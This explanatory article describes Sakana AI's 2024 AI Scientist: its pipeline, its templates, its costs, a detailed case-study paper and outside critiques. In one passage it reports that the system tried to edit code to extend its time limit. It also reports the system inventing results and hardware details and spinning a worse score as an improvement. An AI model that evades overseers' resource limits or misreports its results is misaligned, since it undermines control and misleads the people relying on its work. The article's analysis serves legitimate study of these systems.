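# Sakana AI's 2024 AI Scientist: how it worked, what outside tests found, and the time-limit episode

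## What the AI Scientist is and who built it

The AI Scientist is a program that uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to a finished paper. The user supplies a template containing a small working experiment, a plotting script, a prompt file, a few seed ideas and a LaTeX skeleton for the paper. The program proposes ideas, searches a database of published papers to check whether each idea is new, and edits and runs the experiment. It then writes up the results in the format of a conference paper and scores that paper with an automated reviewer, which is also a language model. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, put the cost at under fifteen dollars a paper.

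Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, announced the AI Scientist on 13 August 2024 and published its code. The system is software built around existing models, though SiliconANGLE's *Sakana AI creates an ‘AI Scientist’ to automate scientific research and discovery* (2024) mistakenly reported it that day as a new generative AI model. Its developers ran it with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-4o from OpenAI, DeepSeek Coder from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Llama 3.1 405B from Meta. Engineers call the surrounding program a harness. It prompts the model, runs the experiment script, stops runs that take too long and returns the errors. The developers are optimistic largely because users can replace the model and keep the harness.

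### The authors

Six people wrote the 2024 paper. Three shared first authorship: Chris Lu of Sakana AI and FLAIR, the Foerster Lab for AI Research at the University of Oxford; Cong Lu of the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute; and Robert Tjarko Lange of Sakana AI. The other three were Jakob Foerster of FLAIR, Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, and David Ha, Sakana AI's chief executive.

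Ha founded the company in 2023 with Llion Jones and Ren Ito. "Sakana" is Japanese for fish, and in a talk published by Sakana AI (2026), Ha explained that intelligence lies in the school, not in the single fish. The AI Scientist grew out of work from earlier in 2024, when, according to Sakana AI's announcement, the company's researchers used language models to discover new objective functions for tuning other language models. Clune had written in 2019 about "AI-generating algorithms", the idea that AI research might be automated, and the 2024 paper cites that work as one of its precursors.

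### Models, agents and coding assistants

A large language model produces text one token, or roughly one word, at a time. Lu and colleagues use the standard definition, in which the model estimates p(x_t | x_<t; θ), the probability of the next token x_t given all the tokens before it, where θ stands for the numerical parameters learned in training. The software draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. With enough training data, such a model can write working code and follow long instructions.

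That procedure doesn't guarantee that the text is true. Researchers call text or numbers hallucinations when a model states them as fact without any basis in its data or results. The developers found a small, clear case in one of the papers their system wrote. The paper listed V100 graphics processors as the hardware, but the experiments had run on H100s, and the model had no information about the hardware.

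An agent is a language model placed inside a program that acts on what the model writes. The program may run the model's code and show it any error message, send its literature queries to a search engine, or prompt it to criticise its own draft and try again. The model itself only produces text, so its access to files, processes and the internet depends on the program.

Coding assistants are a common kind of agent. They let a model read and change the files of a software project to add a feature or fix a bug. The AI Scientist edits files through Aider, an open-source coding assistant. With the best models of the time, Aider solved 18.9 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real issues in projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Lu and colleagues called this a remarkable rate and wrote that, together with their own additions, it made full automation possible for the first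 time. Aider still failed on more than four problems in five, though the AI Scientist uses it to edit small, self-contained files.

Running unreviewed code written by a model is risky because a faulty script can fill a disk or start processes without end. The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code can access and how much it can use. The developers recommended that users sandbox the system strictly by running it in a container, restricting internet access to the paper database, and limiting storage. They wrote that their own implementation had "minimal direct sandboxing".

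### Peer review and its scores

Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences, and NeurIPS and ICLR are among the most prestigious in machine learning. Other researchers anonymously read and score each submitted paper, and the authors can answer criticisms in a rebuttal. A senior reviewer, called the area chair, then weighs the reviews and decides whether to accept the paper.

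The automated reviewer fills in the NeurIPS review form, which has separate marks for soundness, presentation and contribution, a mark for the reviewer's own confidence, and an overall score. An overall 2 is a strong reject and a 6 is a weak accept. Lu and colleagues put the average accepted NeurIPS paper at around 6 and set the automated reviewer's acceptance threshold there. The automated reviewer gave a 5, which is below that threshold, to the paper that the developers chose for their detailed case study, and recommended rejection.

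Conferences also host workshops, smaller meetings on a single theme, which review papers too but accept a much larger share of them. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that the main ICLR conference of 2025 accepted 32 per cent of submissions, while the workshop to which they sent papers accepted 70 per cent. Any report that a machine-written paper "passed peer review" should therefore say whether the review was for a workshop or a main conference.

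### Earlier attempts to automate research

The ambition to automate science goes back to at least the early 1970s. Lu and colleagues name two programs from the early decades, DENDRAL, which worked on chemical structures, and the Automated Mathematician. In their account, later work fell short of full automation in one of two ways. Much of it automated a single step, such as using language models to brainstorm ideas, draft manuscripts or help with code. The rest searched for discoveries within a space that people had defined beforehand. Programs looked for new materials among candidates with predefined parameters, and in machine learning they tuned a neural network's settings or chose its layout from a hand-made range of options. Some of these searches produced impressive results, and Lu and colleagues cite FunSearch in mathematics and GNoME in materials science as examples, but neither system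 wrote a paper about its findings.

The developers claimed that their system joined all the steps in one program and could rewrite the experiment's code without being limited to a fixed set of changes.

The abstract of the 2024 paper claims "the first comprehensive framework for fully automatic scientific discovery". The introduction more modestly claims the first fully automated pipeline for "end-to-end paper generation". An earlier robot called Adam casts some doubt on the broader claim. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes how, between 2004 and 2009, Adam generated hypotheses about yeast genetics, chose experiments to test them and carried them out on automated laboratory equipment. People gave Adam a logical model of the organism, the laboratory methods and the space to search, and they interpreted the results.

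Adam did not write or review papers, so it does not contradict the narrower claim. The broader claim depends heavily on the word "fully", and the AI Scientist also starts from something humans made, the template.

### Versions since 2024

The name now covers several systems, and results for one of them often circulate as results for another.

- August 2024: The AI Scientist, which later papers call v1. It depends on human-written templates, and its developers did not submit its papers to human reviewers.
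- April 2025: The AI Scientist-v2, the subject of Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*. It writes its own starting code. The team submitted three of its manuscripts to an ICLR workshop, where one scored above the average acceptance threshold; the team then withdrew it, as it had decided beforehand.
- March 2026: a paper in *Nature* on the whole line of work. Oxford's catalogue entry for *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026) gives 25 March as the date of publication.
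- October 2026: The Agentic Scientist, whose code sits in a repository named AI-Scientist-v3. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, all five of them at Sakana AI, present it as a system that can run alone or assist a human researcher.

The *Nature* paper is the most likely source of confusion because it uses the name "The AI Scientist" both for a mode that needs templates and for one that does not. Sakana AI says the paper consolidates the first two releases. The manuscript that passed workshop review came from the mode without templates, so it provides evidence about the 2025 system but little about the quality of the August 2024 papers.

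### What the disagreements are about

The developers say the 2024 system showed that the complete research cycle can be automated at low cost, and that its best papers earn a weak accept from their own automated reviewer. Their paper lists many of the system's faults and advises readers to treat the generated papers as hints of promising ideas, not to take their scientific content at face value. They expect the faults to diminish as the underlying models improve. They were still enthusiastic in 2026, when Clune, in UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, called the *Nature* paper the dawn of a new chapter in human history.

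The fullest outside test comes from Joeran Beel and Moritz Baumgart at the University of Siegen and Min-Yen Kan at the National University of Singapore. They installed the 2024 system and ran it on a template they wrote for recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, which they posted in February 2025, reports poor judgements of novelty, experiments that often failed, and manuscripts at the level of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They also called the system a significant leap forward and regarded its failings as technical hurdles that later systems would probably clear. The testers and the developers therefore largely agree on the long-run direction, but they disagree about what the 2024 system could already do and how clearly the announcement conveyed this.

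A separate argument concerns how the system responded to a time limit. In some runs, when an experiment exceeded the limit the developers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Within two days, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) wrote in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* that the program had "tried to rewrite its code to get around resource restrictions". A user who shared the piece on the forum The Motte summed it up as "unprompted instrumental convergence". Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and freedom from interference. For people who take the thesis seriously, an early instance in a working system would be important news.

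Others thought the alarm was misplaced. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* that the story had spread because the system "supposedly" went rogue. Sceptics point out that, as far as anyone outside the project knows, nobody had told the model to leave the limit alone or marked it as different from the rest of the code. They argue that there was no sandbox to break out of and that the program was doing its job, which was to edit code.

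## How the system turns a template into a paper

The AI Scientist's developers gave the model only some of the code to edit and kept the rest for the harness. Lu and colleagues divide the process into idea generation, experiments and write-up, and their paper follows one idea through all three phases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed the idea under the name `adaptive_dual_scale_denoising`. It concerns diffusion models, which generate new data by removing noise step by step.

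### What people supply

A template is a folder of files that someone has to write before the system can work on a topic. In the instructions that accompany the code, Lu and colleagues list its parts:

- `experiment.py`, the script that trains a small model and saves the results
- `plot.py`, which draws figures from the saved results
- `prompt.json`, which describes the topic for the language model
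- `seed_ideas.json`, which holds an example idea or two
- `latex/template.tex`, the skeleton of the paper, with some citations already in place

The user first runs the untouched `experiment.py` and saves the output in a folder named `run_0`. These results are the baseline for later experiments. The developers ask users to repeat this step on every machine that will run the system, because running times differ with the hardware. The user then types one command that names the language model, the template and the number of ideas. After that, the program needs no human input until it finishes.

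Anyone can write a template for a new topic, as long as a computer can investigate the topic by running code and the template uses the file names and results format that the harness requires. Outside users have contributed templates for infectious diseases, earthquake prediction and quantum chemistry, among other subjects, but the developers don't maintain them. The Siegen testers also started each research cycle from a prompt file and a lightweight Python baseline, according to *AI Scientist in Practice* (2025).

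Much scientific judgement therefore goes into the template. Its author chooses the datasets, the measure of success and a baseline that already works. The model can rewrite the script, but the developers' prompt rules out any further datasets or resources. The automated reviewer listed the narrow choice of data as a weakness of the dual-scale paper, but Lu and colleagues pointed out that they had imposed those datasets and that the system could not download others.

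### The three released topics

The first template is about small diffusion models. During training, a network learns to remove random noise that software has added to real examples. The trained network can start from pure noise and produce a new example. Image generators work this way, but the template's examples are only points on a plane. They come from four distributions, including a pair of crescent moons and the outline of a dinosaur. The script uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to estimate how much the generated points differ from the true ones. For distributions p and q, this is the average under p of log(p(x)/q(x)). It is zero when p and q are the same, so lower is better. The developers chose such simple data partly because researchers have studied it much less than images, which might leave room for new contributions.

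The second template, NanoGPT, trains a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next character in a text. The script trains three times on the works of Shakespeare, from a different random starting point each time, and once on each of two other standard text collections, enwik8 and text8. It reports the running time and the loss (a measure of prediction error) on both the training text and text held back from training. Researchers have already optimised this task heavily, which the developers say makes significant improvements hard to find.

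The third template is about grokking, which is when a network memorises its training examples early but begins to answer unseen examples correctly only much later, and quite suddenly. Researchers don't fully understand why this happens. The template trains a transformer on four synthetic datasets of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, and records how many training steps the transformer needs to reach perfect accuracy on unseen examples. The developers consider this template better suited to open questions, such as when grokking occurs, because an idea can be informative without beating a baseline.

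All three templates use small models that train quickly. The developers say they kept the experiments small to save computing time, and that the method is not fundamentally limited to this scale.

### How the model generates ideas

The harness first sends the model a prompt containing the topic description, the full text of `experiment.py` and every idea in the archive so far. Each run's archive starts with only the seed ideas. The developers gave one or two seeds for each template, such as a change to the learning rate or batch size, and had the model add fifty more.

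The AI Scientist generates ideas using a method from evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a collection of candidate solutions and makes new ones by randomly altering old ones. In the AI Scientist, a language model produces the new ideas instead of random alteration. The system adds each idea to an archive and includes it in the prompt for the next one.

The prompt casts the model as an ambitious PhD student who wants to publish a significant paper. The model must propose an idea that is feasible with the code provided and significant beyond the particular dataset. It first writes out its reasoning, including how the idea differs from the earlier ones, then fills in a structured record that the harness can process. The harness returns the record to the model for up to three rounds of reflection, in which the model can revise the idea or leave it unchanged.

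The dual-scale idea came from the sixth iteration of its run. Its record looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | `adaptive_dual_scale_denoising` |
| Title | Eleven words about denoising at two scales to balance features in simple diffusion models |
| Experiment | Give the denoising network a global branch and a local branch, let it learn how to weight them at each step, and compare it with the original on all datasets |
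| Interestingness | 9 out of 10 |
| Feasibility | 8 out of 10 |
| Novelty | 8 out of 10 |
| novel | true |

The model awards all three scores itself. The developers prompt it to be cautious and realistic, but acknowledge that it tends to overrate its ideas. In one grokking run, for example, Claude gave each of its first six ideas 8 or 9 for interestingness, 7 or 8 for feasibility, and 7 to 9 for novelty. The seed idea in the same archive had 6, 4 and 4. The scores for the six generated ideas are too close together to be much help in choosing among them, and the developers describe no cut-off based on the scores. They filter the ideas with a separate check, whose outcome is the last entry in the record.

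### How the novelty check works

The model estimates the numerical novelty score when it writes the idea. The harness then gives the model access to Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and prompts it to search there before deciding on the true-or-false label.

The harness allows up to ten rounds of searching for each idea. In each round, it sends the model the idea and the results of the previous query, which are empty at the start. The model reasons briefly, then writes either a new query or a decision. The harness sends any query to Semantic Scholar and returns the top ten papers with their abstracts. The model can end the search in any round by writing "Decision made: novel." or "Decision made: not novel."

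The language model that proposes an idea also decides whether it is novel. The developers try to offset this by telling the model in the prompt to "be a harsh critic for novelty" and to require enough of a contribution for a new conference or workshop paper. Semantic Scholar receives only a search phrase and returns a list of papers, and the model judges novelty from their titles and abstracts, without the full papers.

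The model should call an idea not novel if it finds a paper that overlaps significantly with it, and novel if it has searched sufficiently and found no such paper. The model also decides when it has searched enough, and a poor search can make an old idea look new. In the prompt, the developers advise the model that a query works best if it can recall the exact name of the paper or its authors. This is sensible advice, but it helps most with work the model already knows from its training.

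The system should discard any idea that fails the literature search, but users of the released code can skip this check. Lu and colleagues suggest doing so if Semantic Scholar is slow or unavailable, so a paper from the public version may not have gone through the search.

### How the experiments run

Each remaining idea goes to Aider, the coding assistant, along with its title, the experimental plan and the baseline results. The model first lists the runs to make. To study the effect of a setting, for instance, it should choose the values to try. It has at most five runs and does not need to repeat the baseline.

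The model then edits `experiment.py` for the first item on its list, and the harness executes the edited script with the command `python experiment.py --out_dir=run_1`. The next run goes into `run_2`, and so on. The edited script has to work with this command, without any extra arguments.

If the script crashes, the harness returns the error message to Aider, and the model tries to fix the code. The harness also returns a failure message when a run exceeds the time limit, which Lu and colleagues set at 7,200 seconds (two hours) in the reported experiments. The model is therefore expected to fix a slow experiment as it would a bug, by editing the script. The experiment prompt they print includes the number of runs allowed but not the time limit for each.

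The model has up to four attempts at each run according to the developers' table of settings, though their description of the method allows four more after a first failure. Even on the lower count, an idea could in theory occupy a processor for forty hours, if all five runs used four attempts of two hours each. In practice, about fifty ideas took some twelve hours on eight graphics processors, or just under two processor-hours per idea for the whole process, so most runs must have finished well within the limit.

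After a successful run, the harness gives the results to Aider, and the model writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal. The model can then revise the plan before editing the script again. Aider keeps the history of the work available to the model, which can use early results to choose later experiments.

In the dual-scale case, the template's script contained a single denoising network. The model replaced it with two, a global one G and a local one L, and added a small third network that produces the weights w₁ and w₂. The new output was

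output = w₁(t) · G(x, t) + w₂(t) · L(x′, t), with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Here x is the noisy point and t is the current denoising step. The point x′ comes from a layer that turns the two coordinates of x into four numbers. The local network uses the first two. The weights depend on t, so the balance between the branches can shift during denoising. A softmax function keeps both weights between 0 and 1.

The model arrived at this version by revising the weight network after disappointing earlier results. According to a comment in the code, it added another hidden layer and a different activation function. It also made the program return the weights along with the denoised point so that it could plot the weights later.

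### How the model makes figures it cannot see

After the experiments, the model edits `plot.py`, which plots only the runs included in its list of labels. The harness executes the script with a limit of 600 seconds. In the dual-scale case, the model added a plot that wasn't in the template, showing how the weights change during denoising.

The model then describes each figure in `notes.txt`, with the name of the image file. In the prompt, the developers ask for in-depth notes and explain that somebody else will use them to write a report. The 2024 system cannot see images, so it can only describe what a figure should show, using the plotting code and the numerical results. It cannot notice if a line runs off the page or two labels overlap, and the write-up phase depends on the same notes.

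### Which files belong to the model and which to the harness

The harness and the experiment are separate programs. The released code divides them as follows:

| Files | Purpose | Who changes them |
|---|---|---|
| `prompt.json`, `seed_ideas.json` | Topic description and example ideas | The user, before the run |
| `run_0` | Baseline results | The user, by running the original script |
| `experiment.py` | The experiment | The model, through Aider |
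| `plot.py` | The figures | The model, through Aider |
| `notes.txt` | The journal and figure descriptions | The model, through Aider |
| `latex/template.tex` | The paper | The model, through Aider; the harness inserts reference entries |
| `launch_scientist.py` and the `ai_scientist` folder | The harness, which sends prompts, starts runs and enforces limits | The developers, or users who adapt the code, for instance to add support for another language model |

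The harness file `perform_experiments.py` contains the loop that prompts Aider, runs `experiment.py` and stops it after two hours. The model edits `experiment.py` and is not asked to edit the loop. In the released version, these edits can make an experiment faster or slower, but the two-hour limit is set in `perform_experiments.py`.

This arrangement controls which files Aider opens for editing, but it is much weaker than a sandbox. Once the harness starts `experiment.py`, the script runs as an ordinary Python program with whatever access the machine allows, so the developers recommend using a container.

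### How the system writes the paper

In the write-up phase, Aider uses the notes, saved results and figures to fill in the LaTeX skeleton one section at a time. Lu and colleagues give the order as introduction, background, methods, experimental setup, results and conclusion, but the released code starts with the title and abstract. Earlier sections stay in the prompt to help keep later ones consistent with them. For each section, the model also receives a few tips based on a popular guide to writing machine-learning papers, and it revises the section once before moving on.

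Several of the instructions are meant to prevent hallucination. The developers tell the model to use only real results from its notes and from figures that the code has generated. An early version of the prompt asked for confidence intervals and ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see whether it matters. The system had not always run such experiments, and it sometimes made up an entire table of results. The developers then told it to include only results it had directly observed. The released prompts also forbid the model to make up hardware details, a mistake it made in the dual-scale paper, which named the wrong graphics processor.

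The related-work section is only an outline at this point. To complete it, the harness gives the model up to twenty rounds of searching Semantic Scholar. In each round, the model identifies the most important citation still missing from the draft and writes a query for it. The harness returns the search results, and the model selects any papers worth citing and describes where to cite them. The harness then copies the reference details from the database straight into the LaTeX file, and Aider adds the citations to the text.

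Copying the details from the database makes an invented reference less likely, but the cited paper may still not support the sentence, because the model chooses from abstracts here too. The model can stop before using every round if it judges that the draft has enough citations, and the dual-scale paper ended with nine references.

After completing the draft, the model revises it section by section to cut repetition and tighten the argument. In the released code, it reconsiders the title first. The dual-scale paper's title changed from the long one in its idea record to "DualScale Diffusion: Adaptive Feature Balancing for Low-Dimensional Generative Models".

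The last step turns the LaTeX file into a PDF. The released code first checks for missing figures, duplicate section headings and citations without a matching reference, and prompts the model to correct them. It then runs a linter, a program that searches for likely errors in the file, and passes the warnings to Aider for up to five rounds of correction before compiling the paper. These checks cover the form of the document, so a false statement in correct LaTeX passes all of them.

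The eleven-page dual-scale paper reported the result of every experiment, in places under names such as "Run 2". The developers list both among its faults, because authors normally leave out intermediate versions and the labels of their log files. Both can be traced to the process, since the harness numbers the runs, the model keeps its journal by those numbers, and the released code includes a writing tip to report all the results.

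A program extracts the text from the finished PDF and passes it to the automated reviewer. Like the model that writes the paper, the reviewer can't see images, so a paper can be plotted, written and scored without any model looking at its figures.

### The feedback loop that the reported runs left open

In Sakana AI's announcement, Lu and colleagues describe the review as part of a continuing cycle. The system could use its reviews to improve the current project or add them to the archive so that the next ideas build on earlier papers. They compare this cycle to how the human scientific community works, and "open-ended" in the 2024 paper's title refers to it.

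In the paper's experiments, however, the developers generated the ideas without waiting for any papers or reviews, so that they could test many ideas in parallel and pay for idea generation only once. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from their formal description. When Claude proposed the dual-scale idea in the sixth iteration, its prompt could contain the earlier ideas and their self-assigned scores, but no reviews of papers based on them.

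Within each project, the system could use the results of one run to change its plan for the next, as it did for the weight network. The model produced the fifty ideas in a batch as variations, with its earlier proposals in view, but it did not use experimental results from earlier projects to develop later ideas.

The developers report that this shortcut caused no drop in quality, as measured by the automated reviewer's average score. That supports the shortcut but raises doubt about whether the system gets better by building on its own discoveries. Either the feedback from reviews did little to improve the ideas, or the scores were too coarse to register an improvement. The 2024 runs do not show which explanation is right, and they provide no evidence that the system improves in this way.

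## The developers' case: complete papers at about fifteen dollars each

Lu and colleagues base their case on the program's finished papers rather than on the feedback loop. In about a week, the program went from an idea to a finished paper hundreds of times, for a few dollars a paper. Earlier discovery programs such as FunSearch had stopped before the write-up. The developers think the write-up matters because people can read a paper and use what they learn, and because conferences already have standards for judging papers, which the developers could apply to machine-written ones. A paper can also describe almost any kind of study, because it combines prose, figures and code. In its launch announcement, Sakana AI said that AI researchers had joked for decades about needing an AI to write their papers, and that this had become possible.

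The developers published their code, papers, run files and logs, so outsiders can check what the system did. Users can choose their own model. Lu and colleagues found that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, wrote slightly worse papers but offered lower costs, guaranteed availability and more transparency. They found Llama the most convenient of the four models because the other providers often limited their requests.

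The developers' case is strongest if the papers only have to help researchers find ideas worth testing properly. Even a paper with a wrong explanation can do that. Researchers often have more ideas than time, and the developers suggest that the system could take a first look at all of them. If papers cost only a few dollars each, the system might be worth using even when most of them produce nothing useful.

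The developers also expected the system to improve. They thought models that can process images would fix the figures, cheaper computing would allow larger and fairer experiments, and competition among model companies would produce better models. In 2026, Sakana AI added that machine-learning systems often overtake people surprisingly soon after the systems first start working. The 2024 trial could not test this forecast because all four models had come out within a few months of one another.

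### The trial

Lu and colleagues ran each of the four models on each of the three templates, twelve runs in all. Each run produced about fifty ideas and took about twelve hours on eight H100 processors. Twelve runs in sequence would take about six days, which fits the developers' remark that they did most of the work on a single eight-processor machine in a week.

In the table below, an idea passed its experiments if the system completed them, and it became a paper if the manuscript then compiled into a PDF. The costs are approximate.

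| Template | Model | Ideas | Experiments passed | Papers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 38 | 38 | $250 |
| Diffusion | GPT-4o | 51 | 17 | 16 | $300 |
| Diffusion | DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 32 | 31 | $10 |
| Diffusion | Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 21 | 21 | $120 |
| NanoGPT | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52 | 20 | 20 | $250 |
| NanoGPT | GPT-4o | 52 | 30 | 16 | $300 |
| NanoGPT | DeepSeek Coder | 52 | 23 | 23 | $10 |
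| NanoGPT | Llama 3.1 405B | 52 | 21 | 21 | $120 |
| Grokking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 25 | 25 | $250 |
| Grokking | GPT-4o | 51 | 22 | 13 | $300 |
| Grokking | DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 38 | 36 | $10 |
| Grokking | Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 30 | 30 | $120 |

Adding up the three templates gives these totals:

| Model | Ideas | Papers | Share of ideas that became papers | Cost | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
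| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 83 | 54% | $750 | $9.04 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 45 | 29% | $900 | $20.00 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 90 | 58% | $30 | $0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 72 | 47% | $360 | $5.00 |
| All four | 616 | 290 | 47% | $2,040 | $7.03 |

Most of the ideas that failed did so before the write-up. Of the 616 ideas, 317 got through their experiments, and about a hundred of the rest had already failed the novelty check. Another 27 failed during writing, 24 of them with GPT-4o, which struggled to write LaTeX that would compile. Completion also varied by template, with Claude finishing 38 papers on diffusion but only 20 on NanoGPT, from almost the same number of ideas.

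These counts are a poor guide to quality. DeepSeek Coder produced the most papers, although it often failed to call Aider's tools correctly. When the developers read the papers, they found Claude's consistently the best, GPT-4o's second best and Llama's the worst overall. They also report that papers by DeepSeek Coder and Llama often lacked sections and results. Those two models wrote 162 of the 290 papers counted as completed.

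The *Nature* version, by Yamada and colleagues, lists the same numbers of ideas and the same costs for each run but slightly fewer compiled papers, 269 in total. That would lower the yield to 44 per cent and raise the average cost to $7.58. The difference is too small to affect the developers' argument, but it helps to say which version a quoted total comes from.

### What the fifteen dollars covers

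The developers divided the cost of each run by the number of papers it produced, so their price includes the cost of ideas that failed. They give a range of $10 to $15 a paper, and "less than $15" in the abstract. All three Claude runs meet that limit, at between $6.58 and $12.50 a paper, but the cheapest GPT-4o run cost $18.75 a paper. Together, the Claude and GPT-4o runs produced 128 papers for $1,650, or $12.89 each, which may be where the range comes from.

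According to Lu and colleagues, most of the fifteen dollars went on fees for using the language models to code and write. They describe the costs of running the experiments and the automated reviewer as negligible, and they do not itemise either. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the figure was "based on the computing resources it uses", which readers could take to mean computing time.

The price of the DeepSeek runs suggests that the totals leave out the cost of the processors. Each run used eight H100s for twelve hours, or 96 processor-hours. If the ten dollars for a DeepSeek run had covered only those hours, an H100 would have cost about ten cents an hour, far below any normal rental price. At an illustrative rate of two dollars an hour, the processors would add $192 to each run and $2,304 to the trial. That would bring the total to $4,344, or about fifteen dollars a paper, even with the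 very cheap DeepSeek papers included in the average.

The developers reasonably respond that their experiments left the H100s mostly idle, and they expect cheaper processors would have taken about as long. A user with a modest graphics card might therefore pay little beyond the model fees. This argument applies to these small templates, and Lu and colleagues say the balance of costs could change with larger experiments or in other sciences.

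The totals probably leave out the reviews as well. The developers put the cost of a review at 25 to 50 cents. Reviewing the 36 DeepSeek papers on grokking would therefore have cost at least nine dollars, leaving about one dollar of the reported ten-dollar total for the ideas, code and writing.

The price also excludes human work. People had to write and test each template, and anyone who wants to rely on a paper has to check it.

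### A close look at the dual-scale paper

Lu and colleagues examined one paper in detail, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from the diffusion template. They call it a representative sample, although it is one of ten papers they selected for discussion, and the automated reviewer scored it above the average for its run.

Diffusion researchers want a model to reproduce both the overall shape of the data and the fine detail, and Claude proposed a separate branch of the network for each. The developers considered this idea well motivated and, as far as they knew, not widely studied. They also praised the plan, which included the code change, a comparison with the baseline, the measures to use and extra plots.

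When Claude carried out the plan, the estimated KL divergence on the dinosaur dataset fell from 0.989 to 0.862. Since lower is better, this is a gain of

(0.989 − 0.862) / 0.989 = 12.8%.

The developers checked the paper's main results against the experiment logs and found an exact match. Claude had rounded the long decimals and calculated the percentage correctly. The pictures also looked better, with fewer points far out of place. The paper described the algorithm precisely in mathematical notation and reported that the new method needed more computation.

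On the crescent moons, however, the divergence rose from 0.090 to 0.093. Claude reported this as a "3.3% improvement", although it is 3.3 per cent worse. The developers treat this as an example of the paper's positive spin on its results. It could also be a comparison error, since they say elsewhere that the system has difficulty determining which of two numbers is larger.

Both results also need more repetition. The diffusion template trains one network on each dataset, so the figures do not show how much they would vary between random starts. A change of 0.003 could easily be noise. The gain on the dinosaur dataset is much larger, but it also lacks an estimate of that variation.

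The code contains a subtler mistake, in the layer that was supposed to give the local branch a more detailed view. The layer computes

x′ = Wx + b,

where x has two coordinates and W is a matrix with four rows and two columns, so x′ has four numbers. The local branch reads only the first two. Those depend on the top two rows of W, which amount to an ordinary two-by-two matrix. The layer can stretch, rotate or shift the points, but it does not give the branch any extra dimensions, and the other two numbers have no effect on the output. The code also creates a "downscale" layer that the printed calculation never uses.

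In the *Nature* version, Yamada and colleagues repeat the criticism that the local branch uses only the first two dimensions, but they print different code, in which the layer produces 256 numbers and the branch receives all of them. The 2024 listing matches the criticism.

The mistake undermines the paper's explanation of why its method works. Apart from this faulty layer, nothing obvious in the design would lead one branch to learn the overall shape and the other the detail. The developers suggest that the network works as a mixture of experts, a common design in which several smaller networks share a task and another part decides how much weight each one gets. They note that these weights change during denoising, so the branches seem to do different things, but say the claim needs more rigorous study.

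A simpler explanation for the 12.8 per cent gain is that the new network is larger. With the default settings in the template that Yamada and colleagues print, the original network has about 296,000 adjustable parameters. The new design in the 2024 listing has about 659,000 across its two branches and weighting network, more than twice as many. A fair test would compare it with a single network of that size. Without that comparison, the gain might have nothing to do with using two scales.

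The paper's smaller faults include an invented claim that the experiments used V100 processors and a PyTorch version number that Claude guessed. Lu and colleagues point out that a reader needs some knowledge of the field to find the more serious faults. The automated reviewer asked for more detail about the upscaling step but did not identify the error.

The developers judge the system to be at about the level of an early-stage machine-learning researcher, who can carry out an idea competently but may not know enough to explain why it worked. They imagine a supervisor advising it to refocus the project on mixtures of experts. The comparison fits the coding and the mistaken explanation, but it is too generous given the errors about the moons result and the hardware. A supervisor would expect even a beginner to know whether a score had gone up or down and which machine they had used.

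### What the other selected papers offer

The developers' comments on the other selected papers show more clearly what they mean by a hint. In one, written for the grokking template, the system compared ways of setting a network's initial weights and found that Xavier and orthogonal initialisation led to much faster grokking than the usual defaults. The developers call this a basic investigation with an interesting result that someone could study in more depth.

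Another grokking paper used reversed and negated numbers as extra training examples. This sped up learning considerably, which did not surprise the developers, since such examples often help. They thought the experiments were generally well executed, but the system had failed to write the related-work section. It also failed to write that section in a paper linking grokking to compression.

In the diffusion template, one paper varied the amount of noise by each point's location, using a coarse five-by-five grid and a finer twenty-by-twenty one. The developers called this creative and reported dramatic improvements across the datasets. Another paper added a second network to judge the generated points. Its numerical results were about the same as the baseline's, but the developers saw fewer stray points in the final figures, a difference the system had no way to notice.

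The NanoGPT papers show that good results can be misleading. In "StyleFusion", the system added a "style adapter" that adjusted the network's internal state for every token. The results were strong, but the developers suspected that the extra parameters might explain them. The paper also didn't explain how the system obtained the style labels for training. In the code, the labels appeared to be random and to change at every update, in which case the network could not have learned style from them. A second paper used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and reward, to adjust the learning rate during training. Lu and colleagues thought Q-learning was unsuitable for a setting that changes so much, though it happened to work.

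This is fair support for the claim that the papers contain ideas worth a second look. But the developers chose these papers themselves, and their comments do not show how many of the other 280 contain anything as useful.

### The faults that the developers concede

Lu and colleagues list the system's faults at length, and their wording indicates roughly how common they found each one:

| Fault | How often, in the developers' words | Remedy they suggest or tried |
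|---|---|---|
| Aider fails to implement the idea | "a significant fraction" of ideas | Better models |
| The code does something other than the stated idea | "may" happen, and can be hard to catch | Check by hand; perhaps add a model that looks for errors in the code |
| Unfair comparisons lead to deceptive or inaccurate conclusions | "often" | More experiments as computing gets cheaper |
| The model misjudges which number is larger, or forgets that it has changed the measure | "occasionally" | Keep every file so that others can reproduce the results |
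| The model invents entire results | "rarely" | Tell it to include only results it has observed |
| The model invents facts such as the hardware | "frequently" | None given in their list |
| Plots are unreadable or tables run off the page | "sometimes" | Models that can see |

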